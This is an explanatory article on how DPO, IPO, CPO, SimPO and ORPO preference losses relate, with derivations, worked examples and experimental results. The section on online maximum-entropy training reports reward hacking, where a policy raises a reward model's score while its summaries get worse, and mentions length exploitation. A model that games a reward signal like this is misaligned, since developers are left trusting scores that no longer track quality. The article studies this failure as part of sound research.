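# How DPO, SimPO, ORPO and related preference-optimisation losses are connected

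## Preference pairs, DPO and the form these losses share

Preference optimisation trains a large language model on comparisons, each consisting of two responses to the same prompt and a label for the better one. It comes after developers have trained the model to predict text from a very large corpus and fine-tuned it on examples of good answers. For several years the standard method was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers fit a separate reward model to the comparisons and then use reinforcement learning to train the language model towards responses with high reward. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) replaced these two steps with a single loss function on the language model itself. Under certain assumptions, the optimum of this loss is the policy that RLHF aims for.

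Many variants of DPO followed. By the end of 2024 they included Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), Contrastive Preference Optimization (CPO), Odds Ratio Preference Optimization (ORPO) and Simple Preference Optimization (SimPO). Each came with its own motivation and notation, and usually a claim to outperform DPO. But the losses differ in only a few places, and most of the differences are easier to see in the algebra than in the names.

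### Pairs and log-probabilities

A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y_w$ (the winner) and a dispreferred response $y_l$ (the loser). Researchers obtain pairs in different ways. In Rafailov and colleagues' procedure, the fine-tuned model writes two completions and a person picks one. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, sampled five responses per prompt from the model they were about to train, scored them with a ranking model and kept the best and the worst. For machine translation, Xu, Sharaf and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Preference Optimization*, took three translations of each sentence (one human, one from GPT-4, one from their own model), scored them with two automatic quality metrics and discarded the one with the middle score. Many of their losers are good translations with a small flaw. The labels always rank a response relative to the other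 one in its pair, so a winner may be poor or a loser excellent.

A language model writes a response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, with a probability for each possible next token. The probability of the whole response is the product of these, so its logarithm is a sum:

$$\log \pi(y\mid x)=\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log \pi(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t}).$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, the language model treated as a probability distribution over responses, and $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the response. Every term in the sum is zero or negative, so longer responses tend to have lower summed log-probabilities even when each token is quite predictable. Dividing the sum by $|y|$ gives the average log-probability, which does not automatically fall as responses get longer. Some preference losses use the sum and others use the average.

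Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the stage before preference training, minimises $-\log\pi(y\mid x)$ on responses that the developers want the model to imitate. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, fine-tuned a 350-million-parameter model this way on only the preferred responses from Anthropic's HH-RLHF comparisons, and tracked the log-probabilities of both the preferred and dispreferred responses. Both rose together, and the dispreferred responses sometimes ended up more probable than the preferred ones. The supervised loss has no term that pushes down the probability of the dispreferred response, so preference losses add one.

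### From the Bradley–Terry model to DPO

To turn comparisons into a training signal one needs some account of how preferences arise. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, which gives every response a numerical reward $r(x,y)$ and makes the probability of a preference depend on the difference:

$$p(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

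If two responses have equal rewards, each is equally likely to be preferred. A response whose reward is one unit higher has a 73% chance of being preferred, and a two-unit difference raises this to 88%. Adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change these probabilities, and the DPO derivation relies on this property.

The model is an assumption about the people or systems that supply the labels, and *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) lists two ways it can be wrong. Preferences can be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A, when different qualities decide different comparisons. No set of rewards can reproduce such a cycle. Annotators can also have different tastes, and pairwise labels alone do not reveal which mixture of tastes produced them.

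RLHF fits the reward by maximum likelihood, that is, by minimising $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$ over the dataset. It then looks for the policy that maximises, on average over prompts,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

The second term penalises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the policy from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is a frozen copy of the starting point, normally the SFT model. This divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over responses drawn from the policy, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Rafailov and colleagues include this term because the reward model is accurate only near the responses it was fitted on, and because without the penalty the policy may collapse onto a few high-reward answers.

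This objective has an exact solution. For one prompt, write out the KL term and divide everything by $-\beta$, so that the task becomes to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}-\frac{1}{\beta}r(x,y)\right].$$

The reward can move inside the logarithm, where it multiplies $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ by $\exp(r/\beta)$. That product is not yet a probability distribution, because it need not sum to one. Dividing it by its own sum $Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$, the partition function, repairs this and defines a policy

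$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}{Z(x)}.$$

The quantity to minimise is now $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)-\log Z(x)$. $Z(x)$ does not depend on the policy, and the KL term is smallest, at zero, when $\pi=\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the optimum. It is the reference model reweighted by exponentiated reward. One extra unit of reward multiplies a response's odds against another by about 2.7 when $\beta=1$ and by $e^{10}$, or roughly 22,000, when $\beta=0.1$.

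As a recipe for building the policy this formula is nearly useless, since $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. Rafailov and colleagues ran it backwards instead. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

The intractable term depends on the prompt only. In the Bradley–Terry model one subtracts the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, so $\beta\log Z(x)$ appears once with each sign and cancels. What remains expresses the probability of a preference through the optimal policy and the reference model alone. Putting the trainable policy $\pi$ in the place of $\pi^*$ and taking the negative log-likelihood of the observed choices yields the DPO loss for one pair:

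$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right).$$

Training averages this over the dataset, with no reward model and no sampling from the policy along the way.

The cancellation requires that both responses answer the same prompt and that the preference model depend only on reward differences. The closed form for $\pi^*$ also assumes that the policy can be any distribution, which is not strictly true of a finite network. Expressing the reward through the policy loses no generality under mild assumptions, because Rafailov and colleagues prove that every reward function then differs from some policy's scaled log-ratio to the reference only by a prompt-dependent amount, which affects neither the preferences nor the optimal policy. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*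 (2025) describes the KL penalty as implicit in the use of the reference model, but Raheja and Pochhi add that it holds only at the optimal solution, with nothing to enforce it during training. They also note that the log-ratio is undefined for a response to which the reference model gives zero probability.

The formula is easier to follow with numbers in it. Take a pair whose winner is twice as long as its loser:

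| Response | Tokens | Average log-probability, policy | Average log-probability, reference | Sum, policy | Sum, reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner | 200 | −1.0 | −1.1 | −200 | −220 |
| Loser | 100 | −1.2 | −1.15 | −120 | −115 |

Relative to the reference model, the policy has raised the winner's summed log-probability by 20 and lowered the loser's by 5. With $\beta=0.1$, the argument of $\sigma$ is $0.1\times(20+5)=2.5$, which corresponds to a 92% chance that the winner is preferred. By DPO's measure, the policy already ranks this pair correctly, even though the winner's summed log-probability is still 80 below the loser's. This gap was 105 under the reference model, and the DPO loss depends only on how much it has shrunk.

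### One formula for six losses

The last observation suggests a different grouping of the terms. Call the winner's log-probability minus the loser's under the policy the policy gap, and the same difference under the reference model the reference gap. The DPO argument is then $\beta$ times the summed policy gap minus the summed reference gap, here $0.1\times(-80+105)$. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) rearranges IPO in the same way, as the square of the policy gap minus the reference gap minus a constant. Both are instances of

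$$\mathcal{L}=f\big(s_w-s_l-m\big)+\text{added terms},$$

where $s_w$ and $s_l$ are the scores of the winner and the loser, $m$ is a target margin by which the winner's score should lead, and the link function $f$ converts the result into a loss.

Unified treatments like this one appeared soon after the variants did. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) lets $f$ be any function in a class of convex functions and recovers DPO, IPO and an earlier method called SLiC as special cases. *RainbowPO* (Zhao, Winata and colleagues, 2024) extends the list of components to seven, some of which concern the data or a prompt-dependent scaling. It also gives LN-DPO, which divides each log-ratio in DPO by the length of its response. Six of the losses fit the shared form as follows.

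| Loss | Score of a response $y$ | Margin $m$ | Link $f$ | Added term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | $\beta\log\dfrac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$ | 0 | logistic | none |
| IPO | $\beta\log\dfrac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$ | $\tfrac12$ | squared | none |
| CPO | $\beta\log\pi(y\mid x)$ | 0 | logistic | $-\log\pi(y_w\mid x)$ |
| LN-DPO | $\dfrac{\beta}{\lvert y\rvert}\log\dfrac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$ | 0 | logistic | none |
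| SimPO | $\dfrac{\beta}{\lvert y\rvert}\log\pi(y\mid x)$ | $\gamma$ | logistic | none |
| ORPO | $\log\dfrac{p(y)}{1-p(y)}$, with $\log p(y)=\dfrac{1}{\lvert y\rvert}\log\pi(y\mid x)$ | 0 | logistic, multiplied by $\lambda$ | $-\log p(y_w)$ |

The logistic link is $f(z)=-\log\sigma(z)$ and the squared link is $f(z)=z^2$. CPO, SimPO and ORPO have no reference model, which saves memory and computation; Xu and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for leaving it out. LN-DPO, SimPO and ORPO average over tokens so that response length alone does not determine the comparison. SimPO's constant $\gamma$ is a margin, an idea taken from classification, where a wider margin between classes often improves generalisation. ORPO compares log-odds rather than the log-probabilities used in the other losses. It also includes a supervised term, so training does not need a separate SFT stage.

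The IPO loss appears in several versions in the literature. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) gives the version in the table, with scaled log-ratios and a target of 1/2, and notes that IPO does not depend on the Bradley–Terry model. Other papers leave the log-ratios unscaled and set the target at $1/(2\tau)$. When $\tau=\beta$, these versions agree up to a constant factor, since $(\beta\Delta-\tfrac12)^2=\beta^2(\Delta-\tfrac{1}{2\beta})^2$ for any gap $\Delta$. Raheja and Pochhi use a target of 1, which doubles the target gap at the same $\beta$. Anyone comparing values of $\beta$ across papers should check which version each one uses.

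Zhao and colleagues treat the 1/2 as part of IPO's link function, so their own table shows IPO without a margin, but the loss is the same. The split into score, margin and link is partly bookkeeping, and the reference model is the most useful example of this. In one reading, DPO scores a response by its log-ratio to the reference and has no margin. In another, equally valid reading, DPO scores a response by $\beta\log\pi(y\mid x)$, as CPO does, and has a margin of $\beta$ times the reference gap, which varies from pair to pair. In the example, the second reading gives a score difference of −8 and a margin of −10.5, so the argument is still 2.5. The reference model affects the loss on a pair only through this margin.

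### The gradient: a weight and a direction

Training adjusts the parameters of the policy step by step against the gradient of the loss. Write $z=s_w-s_l-m$ for the argument of the link. The chain rule gives

$$\nabla\mathcal{L}=f'(z)\,\big(\nabla s_w-\nabla s_l\big).$$

The reference model is frozen and the margin does not depend on the policy, so neither has a gradient of its own. For any score built on the summed log-probability, with or without a reference, the result is therefore

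$$\nabla\mathcal{L}=-\,w\,\beta\,\big[\nabla\log\pi(y_w\mid x)-\nabla\log\pi(y_l\mid x)\big],\qquad w=-f'(z).$$

The bracket supplies a direction in parameter space, the one in which the policy gap grows fastest. The scalar $w$ is the pair weight and determines how hard the pair still pushes. With the logistic link $w=\sigma(-z)$, which is close to 1 when the winner's score trails badly, exactly 1/2 at $z=0$, and close to 0 once the winner leads by a wide margin. For DPO this is the gradient that Rafailov and colleagues derive, and they regard the weight as essential: in their experiments, a version without it could cause the language model to degenerate. (Readers who check the published formulas will find two slips. The appendix of the DPO paper swaps winner and loser inside the weight, and the ORPO paper's main text drops the minus sign in front of its gradient.)

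So, as long as the scores use summed log-probabilities, removing the reference model, adding a margin or changing the link changes only $w$, not the bracket. For the same pair and parameters, DPO, IPO and the preference term of CPO produce updates along the same line, though the updates can differ in sign. IPO's squared link has $w=-2z$, which is negative when the gap exceeds its target. In the running example, IPO with $\beta=0.1$ has $z=2.5-0.5=2$ and a weight of −4, so its update would narrow the gap, while DPO's would widen it slightly.

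Two losses that share the same bracket for a single pair can still produce training steps in different directions, because each step averages over many pairs and the losses weight those pairs' brackets differently. After enough steps, the policies will have drifted apart, and even the brackets for individual pairs will differ. A component that affects only the weight can therefore have large effects on the trained model by changing which pairs dominate the average.

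Length normalisation acts on the bracket itself. An averaged score has gradient $\frac{\beta}{|y|}\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)$, and the direction becomes

$$\frac{1}{|y_w|}\nabla\log\pi(y_w\mid x)-\frac{1}{|y_l|}\nabla\log\pi(y_l\mid x).$$

Dividing each response's gradient by its length only scales down DPO's gradient difference when the two responses are equally long. Otherwise, the longer response loses influence relative to the shorter one. If the winner has 200 tokens and the loser has 100, the gradients are multiplied by 1/200 and 1/100, so the loser's gradient counts for twice as much, relative to the winner's, as it does under DPO. ORPO's log-odds also multiply each response's gradient by $1/(1-p(y))$, which affects the direction of the combined gradient too.

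A supervised term adds $-\nabla\log\pi(y_w\mid x)$ to the gradient. CPO sums this log-probability over tokens, and ORPO averages it. The term has no pair weight and does not depend on the loser, so it keeps pushing the winner's probability up even when the preference part of the loss is nearly zero.

### The same pair under four losses

The table below shows the logistic losses applied to the running example. The last two columns give the factor that multiplies the gradient of each response's summed log-probability. This factor is the pair weight times $\beta$, divided by the response's length if the loss averages log-probabilities over tokens. The row for the summed loss without a reference model is CPO without its supervised term.

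| Loss | Settings | Argument $z$ | Pair weight $\sigma(-z)$ | Factor on winner's gradient | Factor on loser's gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | $\beta=0.1$ | 2.5 | 0.076 | 0.0076 | 0.0076 |
| Summed, no reference | $\beta=0.1$ | −8 | 0.9997 | 0.1000 | 0.1000 |
| LN-DPO | $\beta=2$ | 0.3 | 0.426 | 0.0043 | 0.0085 |
| SimPO | $\beta=2,\ \gamma=0.5$ | −0.1 | 0.525 | 0.0052 | 0.0105 |

DPO gives this pair a weight of only 0.076 because the argument is already 2.5. Deleting the reference model and changing nothing else lowers the argument to −8 and raises the weight to almost 1, which makes the gradient on the same two responses about thirteen times as large. The argument is negative because log-probabilities are summed without dividing by length, and the winner has twice as many tokens as the loser. This outweighs the fact that the winner's tokens are more probable on average.

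Averaging removes this. For LN-DPO the winner has gained 0.1 per token on the reference model and the loser has lost 0.05, so $z=2\times0.15=0.3$ and the pair still has a middling weight. SimPO uses the policy's own averages, −1.0 and −1.2, which differ by 0.2. Because $\gamma$ is not multiplied by $\beta$, the required lead in average log-probability is $\gamma/\beta=0.25$, and the pair falls just short of it. Without the margin the argument would be 0.4 and the weight 0.40. These settings are within the ranges that Meng and colleagues recommend, which are 2.0 to 2.5 for $\beta$ and 0.5 to 1.5 for $\gamma$.

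The ranking of the four weights depends more on this pair than on the losses. If the winner also had 100 tokens and all the averages were unchanged, the arguments for LN-DPO and SimPO would stay the same. DPO's argument would fall to 1.5, giving a weight of 0.18. The argument for the summed loss without a reference would rise to 2, giving a weight of 0.12, so this loss would now push the pair less than DPO does.

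The values of $\beta$ also can't be compared directly, because SimPO's multiplies an average over tokens and DPO's multiplies a sum. Dividing SimPO's $\beta$ of 2 by response length gives 0.01 per unit of summed log-probability for the 200-token winner and 0.02 for the 100-token loser, both well below DPO's 0.1.

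## Removing the reference model

There are two standard ways to justify leaving the reference model out of a preference loss. One keeps the DPO loss and picks a reference model whose contribution cancels. The other starts from the reinforcement-learning objective and replaces the KL penalty with a term that depends only on the policy. Both give the same loss, the logistic link applied to $\beta$ times the summed policy gap.

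### A reference that treats all responses alike

Suppose the reference model gives every response to a prompt the same probability $c$. Then $\log c$ appears in both of DPO's log-ratios and drops out:

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{c}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{c}=\beta\log\pi(y_w\mid x)-\beta\log\pi(y_l\mid x).$$

DPO with a uniform reference is exactly CPO without its supervised term, at the same $\beta$. The reference terms cancel even if the reference isn't uniform, as long as it assigns equal probability to the two responses in each pair. That probability can differ from prompt to prompt.

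As a probability distribution, though, the uniform reference runs into trouble. If responses can have any length, there are infinitely many of them. Giving each the same positive probability makes the total infinite, and giving each zero makes the total zero, so no uniform distribution over them exists. A cap on length fixes this, because the number of possible responses $N$ is then finite and $c=1/N$. But the result is an odd reference model. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each additional token multiplies the number of possible strings by 50,000, so nearly all of the probability goes to strings of the maximum length, and nearly all of those are gibberish. (A model that makes every next *token* equally likely is a different reference, since it gives long responses less probability than short ones.)

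None of this affects the loss on a given pair, because $c$ cancels, but it does change the optimal policy. DPO's optimal policy is the reference model reweighted by the reward. An SFT reference already makes most nonsense improbable, and it stays improbable unless its reward is high. With a uniform reference, only the reward can make nonsense improbable.

### The bound behind CPO

Xu and colleagues support the uniform reference with a theorem that compares it to an ideal reference $\pi_w$, a policy that matches the true distribution of preferred responses. The theorem shows that the DPO loss with $\pi_w$, plus a constant, is never larger than the loss with the uniform reference. Minimising the uniform loss therefore minimises an upper bound on the ideal loss, up to that constant.

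The proof is short. Xu and colleagues assume that $\pi_w(y_w\mid x)=1$ for every pair. Write $z$ for $\beta$ times the summed policy gap and $q=\pi_w(y_l\mid x)^\beta$, which lies between 0 and 1. The argument of DPO's logistic function is then $z+\log q$, and the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=\log\!\left(1+\frac{e^{-z}}{q}\right)=\log\big(q+e^{-z}\big)-\log q.$$

The final term does not depend on the policy, so it can move to the other side as the constant. Since $q\le 1$,

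$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}+\log q=\log\big(q+e^{-z}\big)\le\log\big(1+e^{-z}\big),$$

and the right-hand side is the loss with the uniform reference.

The assumption makes the constant infinite, because a policy that gives the winner probability 1 must give the loser probability 0, so $q=0$. If $q$ instead shrinks towards zero, the left-hand side tends to $-z$ and the theorem reduces to $-z\le\log(1+e^{-z})$. This is true for every $z$, but the logistic loss on the right is, if anything, better behaved than $-z$. Minimising $-z$ gives every pair a weight of 1, however well the policy already separates the two responses, so it lacks the weighting that Rafailov and colleagues regard as essential. The bound also loosens as training succeeds, since the two sides differ by 0.69 at $z=0$ and by slightly more than 5 at $z=5$.

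The same algebra works under a weaker condition. For any reference model with summed reference gap $g$,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}-\beta g=\log\big(e^{-\beta g}+e^{-z}\big),$$

which is at most the uniform-reference loss exactly when $g\ge 0$. So the reference model only has to rank the winner at least as high as the loser. SFT models often fail to do so. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, checked two 7-billion-parameter SFT models on validation pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset of responses scored by GPT-4. The winner had the higher probability in only 43.5% of pairs under one model and 43.9% under the other. For the remaining pairs the inequality runs the other way. In the running example the reference gap is −105, so with $\beta=0.1$ the left-hand side is 10.58 and the uniform-reference loss is 8.00.

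The theorem therefore does not show that CPO approximates DPO as people normally use it, with the SFT model as the reference. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of reference departs from common practice, but descriptions of CPO can easily omit this. For example, *InPars+* (2025), a paper on generating synthetic training data for search systems, describes CPO as an approximation of DPO that minimises its upper bound, without mentioning the choice of reference.

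CPO's supervised term comes from the same ideal policy. Xu and colleagues constrain $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_w\,\|\,\pi)$ to stay below a small number, which keeps the policy close to the distribution of preferred responses. They turn the constraint into a penalty with weight 1, and since $\pi_w(y_w\mid x)=1$, the penalty reduces to $-\log\pi(y_w\mid x)$. A loss on the policy gap alone needs a term like this because training can reduce that loss by making both responses less probable, provided the loser's probability falls faster. The supervised term penalises any fall in the winner's probability. Unlike the KL penalty in RLHF, which averages over responses sampled from the policy, it uses only the winners in the dataset.

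In Xu and colleagues' translation experiments, CPO beat DPO. Their 13-billion-parameter starting model averaged 82.66 on the quality metric KIWI-XXL when translating out of English. DPO training lowered this to 82.07, and CPO raised it to 85.74. These figures do not isolate the effect of dropping the reference model, because CPO also adds a supervised term, and DPO improved too when that term was added to it.

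### The derivation from maximum-entropy reinforcement learning

Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning rewards a policy for staying random as well as for earning reward. Treating a whole response as one action, the objective for a prompt is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]+\alpha\,\mathcal{H}(\pi),\qquad \mathcal{H}(\pi)=-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\log\pi(y\mid x)\big],$$

where the entropy $\mathcal{H}$ is large when the policy spreads its probability over many responses, and $\alpha$ sets how much this counts. The link with the uniform reference is immediate. For a uniform distribution $U$ over $N$ responses, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,U)=\log N-\mathcal{H}(\pi)$, so penalising the divergence from $U$ and rewarding entropy differ only by a constant.

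Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, follow DPO's derivation line by line with this objective. The optimal policy is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{e^{\,r(x,y)/\alpha}}{Z(x)},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_y e^{\,r(x,y)/\alpha}.$$

Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y)=\alpha\log\pi^*(y\mid x)+\alpha\log Z(x)$. In the Bradley–Terry model, $\alpha\log Z(x)$ cancels between the two responses, so the loss is $-\log\sigma$ of $\alpha$ times the difference between their summed log-probabilities under the policy. Liu and colleagues had already proved that preference optimisation without a reference model is equivalent to maximum-entropy reinforcement learning. Çağatan and Akgün credit them with this observation and contribute the connection to SimPO.

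That connection is looser than the section title "SimPO is the Maximum Entropy RL" suggests. The derivation produces a logistic loss on summed log-probabilities without a reference model, which is CPO's preference term. SimPO also averages over tokens and subtracts the margin $\gamma$. Çağatan and Akgün say neither component follows from the derivation and call both "post-hoc empirical modifications". They add length normalisation because a loss on raw log-likelihoods is prone to length exploitation. They add the margin as a fixed substitute for the pair-specific margin that DPO gets from its reference model.

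One can try to build length into the objective from the start by replacing the entropy with the average of $-\log\pi(y\mid x)/|y|$, weighted by $\beta$. Setting the derivative to zero then gives

$$r(x,y)=\frac{\beta}{|y|}\big(\log\pi^*(y\mid x)+1\big)+\text{a constant that depends on the prompt}.$$

This is SimPO's score plus $\beta/|y|$. The extra term does not cancel when the two responses differ in length, but it is small. In the running example with $\beta=2$, it contributes $2/200-2/100=-0.01$ to the difference. Length normalisation therefore nearly follows from a modified objective, although that objective's bonus is no longer an entropy and it does not produce $\gamma$.

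The missing uniform distribution causes a related problem in this derivation. In DPO, $Z(x)$ is an average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over responses from the reference model, so it is finite whenever the reward has an upper limit. In the maximum-entropy version, $Z(x)$ is a sum over all responses. If length is unlimited, this sum diverges for any bounded reward, and no optimum exists because the policy can always gain entropy by spreading probability over more and longer strings. Çağatan and Akgün carry over DPO's result that every reward function corresponds to some policy, up to a prompt-dependent amount, but this requires a finite $Z(x)$. Capping response length is enough to ensure that.

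The derivation motivates the reference-free loss but doesn't show how well it works. Liu and colleagues tested the loss on instruction following by removing the reference from DPO without adding a supervised term or length normalisation. They also tried an intermediate option that scores a response by $\log p(x\mid y)$, the log-probability of the prompt given the response. By Bayes' rule, this is equivalent to using the response's probability without any prompt as the reference. Neither version beat DPO with a well-chosen $\beta$.

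DPO's results depended heavily on the choice of $\beta$. Liu and colleagues' model based on Mistral 7B had a length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 of 7.57% before preference training, 14.03% after DPO with the common setting $\beta=0.1$, 16.25% with $\beta=0.01$, and 12.36% with $\beta=0.005$. A second model, based on Llama 2, peaked at $\beta=0.02$ and degenerated at 0.005. With the better $\beta$, DPO also outperformed ORPO, reversing the order reported in earlier work. Comparisons that leave DPO at $\beta=0.1$ may therefore exaggerate the benefit of removing the reference model.

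### The same objective online

DPO and SimPO train offline, on a fixed set of responses. In online training, the policy keeps generating new responses and a reward model scores them. If SimPO is the offline counterpart of maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, the same objective might also work online. Çağatan and Akgün tested whether it does.

They used models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters from the Pythia suite, a family of openly available language models, and trained them on TL;DR, a standard summarisation dataset. The training algorithm was RLOO (REINFORCE Leave-One-Out), which samples several responses to a prompt and judges each one's reward against the average of the others. GPT-4o-mini compared the resulting summaries with the dataset's own. The two objectives entered training as different adjustments to the score $r_\phi$ from the reward model:

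$$r_\phi(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\qquad\text{or}\qquad r_\phi(x,y)-\frac{\beta}{|y|}\log\pi(y\mid x).$$

The second adjustment divides by length because a policy could otherwise increase its entropy bonus by generating longer responses. The KL-constrained runs used $\beta=0.05$ and a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ at every size. The maximum-entropy runs used six coefficients from 0.01 to 0.5.

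The main danger in such training is over-optimisation, or reward hacking, where the reward model's score keeps rising while the responses get worse. The table gives the results for the maximum-entropy runs.

| Model size | Learning rate | Result with the entropy bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 1B | $10^{-6}$ | Over-optimisation at every coefficient |
| 1B | $10^{-7}$ | Stable, and better than the SFT model |
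| 2.8B | $10^{-7}$ and $5\times10^{-8}$ | Over-optimisation at every coefficient, with no gain over the SFT model |
| 6.9B | $10^{-6}$ | Over-optimisation |
| 6.9B | $10^{-7}$ | Stable |

Well-tuned KL-constrained runs were stable at all three model sizes. Their learning rate was ten to twenty times the rates at which the 2.8B model failed with the entropy bonus.

Even the successful runs give little evidence that entropy helps. The 1B model did about as well at a learning rate of $10^{-7}$ with the entropy coefficient set to zero, so the low learning rate kept it stable. The entropy bonus shrank during stable runs and grew in runs that over-optimised. Çağatan and Akgün also measured how far each update moved the policy. This distance stayed bounded in KL-constrained runs but kept increasing in maximum-entropy runs, even in some that looked healthy early on. The 2.8B model still over-optimised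 when they tightened the algorithm's limit on update size from 0.2 to as little as $10^{-4}$.

Their explanation is that the KL penalty pulls the policy back towards the reference model and the entropy bonus does not. The penalty grows as the policy drifts away, whereas the bonus for a response grows as that response becomes less probable. Any restoring force from the bonus pulls towards the uniform distribution, which puts almost all its probability on gibberish.

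To test whether entropy was to blame, Çağatan and Akgün reversed the sign of the bonus so that it rewarded low entropy. At $10^{-6}$, where the 1B model had collapsed, it trained stably with coefficients of 0.05 and 0.1, and 0.05 gave win rates competitive with KL-constrained training. This is fairly good evidence that the entropy bonus contributed to the failure at 1B. At 2.8B, no coefficient produced a stable improvement with either sign, so another factor must also contribute there.

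Each configuration ran with a single random seed. Only the middle-sized model fails, and Çağatan and Akgün say that they cannot fully separate this odd pattern from run-to-run variation. The collapse of the 2.8B model at all six coefficients is harder to attribute to chance. The two adjustments also differ in scale. For a summary of 53 tokens, the maximum length in these runs, an entropy coefficient of 0.5 is about 0.009 per unit of summed log-probability, compared with 0.05 for the KL penalty. All of the results come from one summarisation task. Çağatan and Akgün tried to add a dialogue dataset but could not reproduce the DPO baselines on it.

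### Why the offline loss holds up better

Çağatan and Akgün suggest that SimPO has two safeguards that the online version lacks. It trains only on responses already in the dataset, so the policy cannot explore and find strings that a reward model scores too highly. It also has a target margin, which they think largely serves the purpose of DPO's reference model. In support, they plotted the batch-averaged reference gap while training the 1B model with DPO. The gap stayed within a fairly narrow range, as expected if a constant could replace it.

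This plot is weak evidence because averaging over a batch hides most of the variation between pairs. The DPO and SimPO margins may also differ in sign. On UltraFeedback, where SFT models more often favour the rejected response, DPO's implied margin is negative for most pairs, while SimPO's is positive.

In a more telling experiment, Çağatan and Akgün trained the 1B model on TL;DR with SimPO itself. At a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, which works for DPO, every run over-optimised, for margins $\gamma$ from 0 to 2. The log-probabilities of the responses fell extremely low, and larger margins made this worse. SimPO did much better at $2\times10^{-7}$. Fixed data and a margin were therefore not enough by themselves to prevent over-optimisation, and the outcome again depended on the learning rate. Çağatan and Akgün conclude that a reference model is neither necessary nor sufficient to prevent offline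 over-optimisation, and that stability depends on how learning rate, margin and model capacity interact.

At 1B, the offline and online methods behave much alike, since both fail at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ and both work at one several times lower. The sharp contrast between them comes from the 2.8B model, for which Çağatan and Akgün report no SimPO run. Outside this setting, the evidence for SimPO's offline stability is its good performance with larger models on chat data. Those experiments differ from the summarisation tests in model, task and data, so it is hard to say which difference matters.

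### Putting a reference back

The step from DPO to CPO can also be reversed. Richardson, Srikumar and Sabharwal (2024), in *Understanding the Logic of Direct Preference Alignment through Logic*, define the "reference form" of a loss as the same loss with the reference gap subtracted from its score difference. They leave out the supervised terms of CPO and ORPO and treat length normalisation as optional. CPO's score difference is the policy gap, so its reference form is DPO.

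For ORPO the result is

$$\log\frac{p(y_w)}{1-p(y_w)}-\log\frac{p(y_l)}{1-p(y_l)}-\log\frac{p_{\text{ref}}(y_w)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_l)},$$

which is a new loss. It compares the policy's log-odds with the reference model's log-probabilities, so the two sides are not in the same units. One could also subtract the reference model's log-odds, which would give yet another loss. With the average log-probabilities from the running example, ORPO's score difference is 0.300. The reference form lowers it to 0.250, and subtracting log-odds would lower it to 0.226. There is more than one way to add a reference to ORPO, whereas for CPO both recipes of this kind that use the policy's own score lead to DPO.

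To say what separates CPO from ORPO, Richardson and colleagues translate losses into propositional logic. They take "the winner is a valid response" and "the loser is a valid response" as two statements that can each be true or false, with probabilities $p=p(y_w)$ and $q=p(y_l)$. Treating the statements as independent gives a weight to each of the four combinations. A loss then corresponds to a choice of which combinations count for the winner and which for the loser:

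| Winner valid | Loser valid | Weight | CPO | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | $pq$ | counts for both | ignored |
| yes | no | $p(1-q)$ | counts for winner | counts for winner |
| no | yes | $(1-p)q$ | counts for loser | counts for loser |
| no | no | $(1-p)(1-q)$ | ignored | ignored |

Adding up the CPO column gives $pq+p(1-q)=p$ for the winner and $q$ for the loser, and the logarithm of $p/q$ is the policy gap. The ORPO column gives $p(1-q)$ and $(1-p)q$, whose ratio is the odds ratio. Both losses express the rule that the winner must be valid if the loser is. They differ only in the first row, where both responses are valid.

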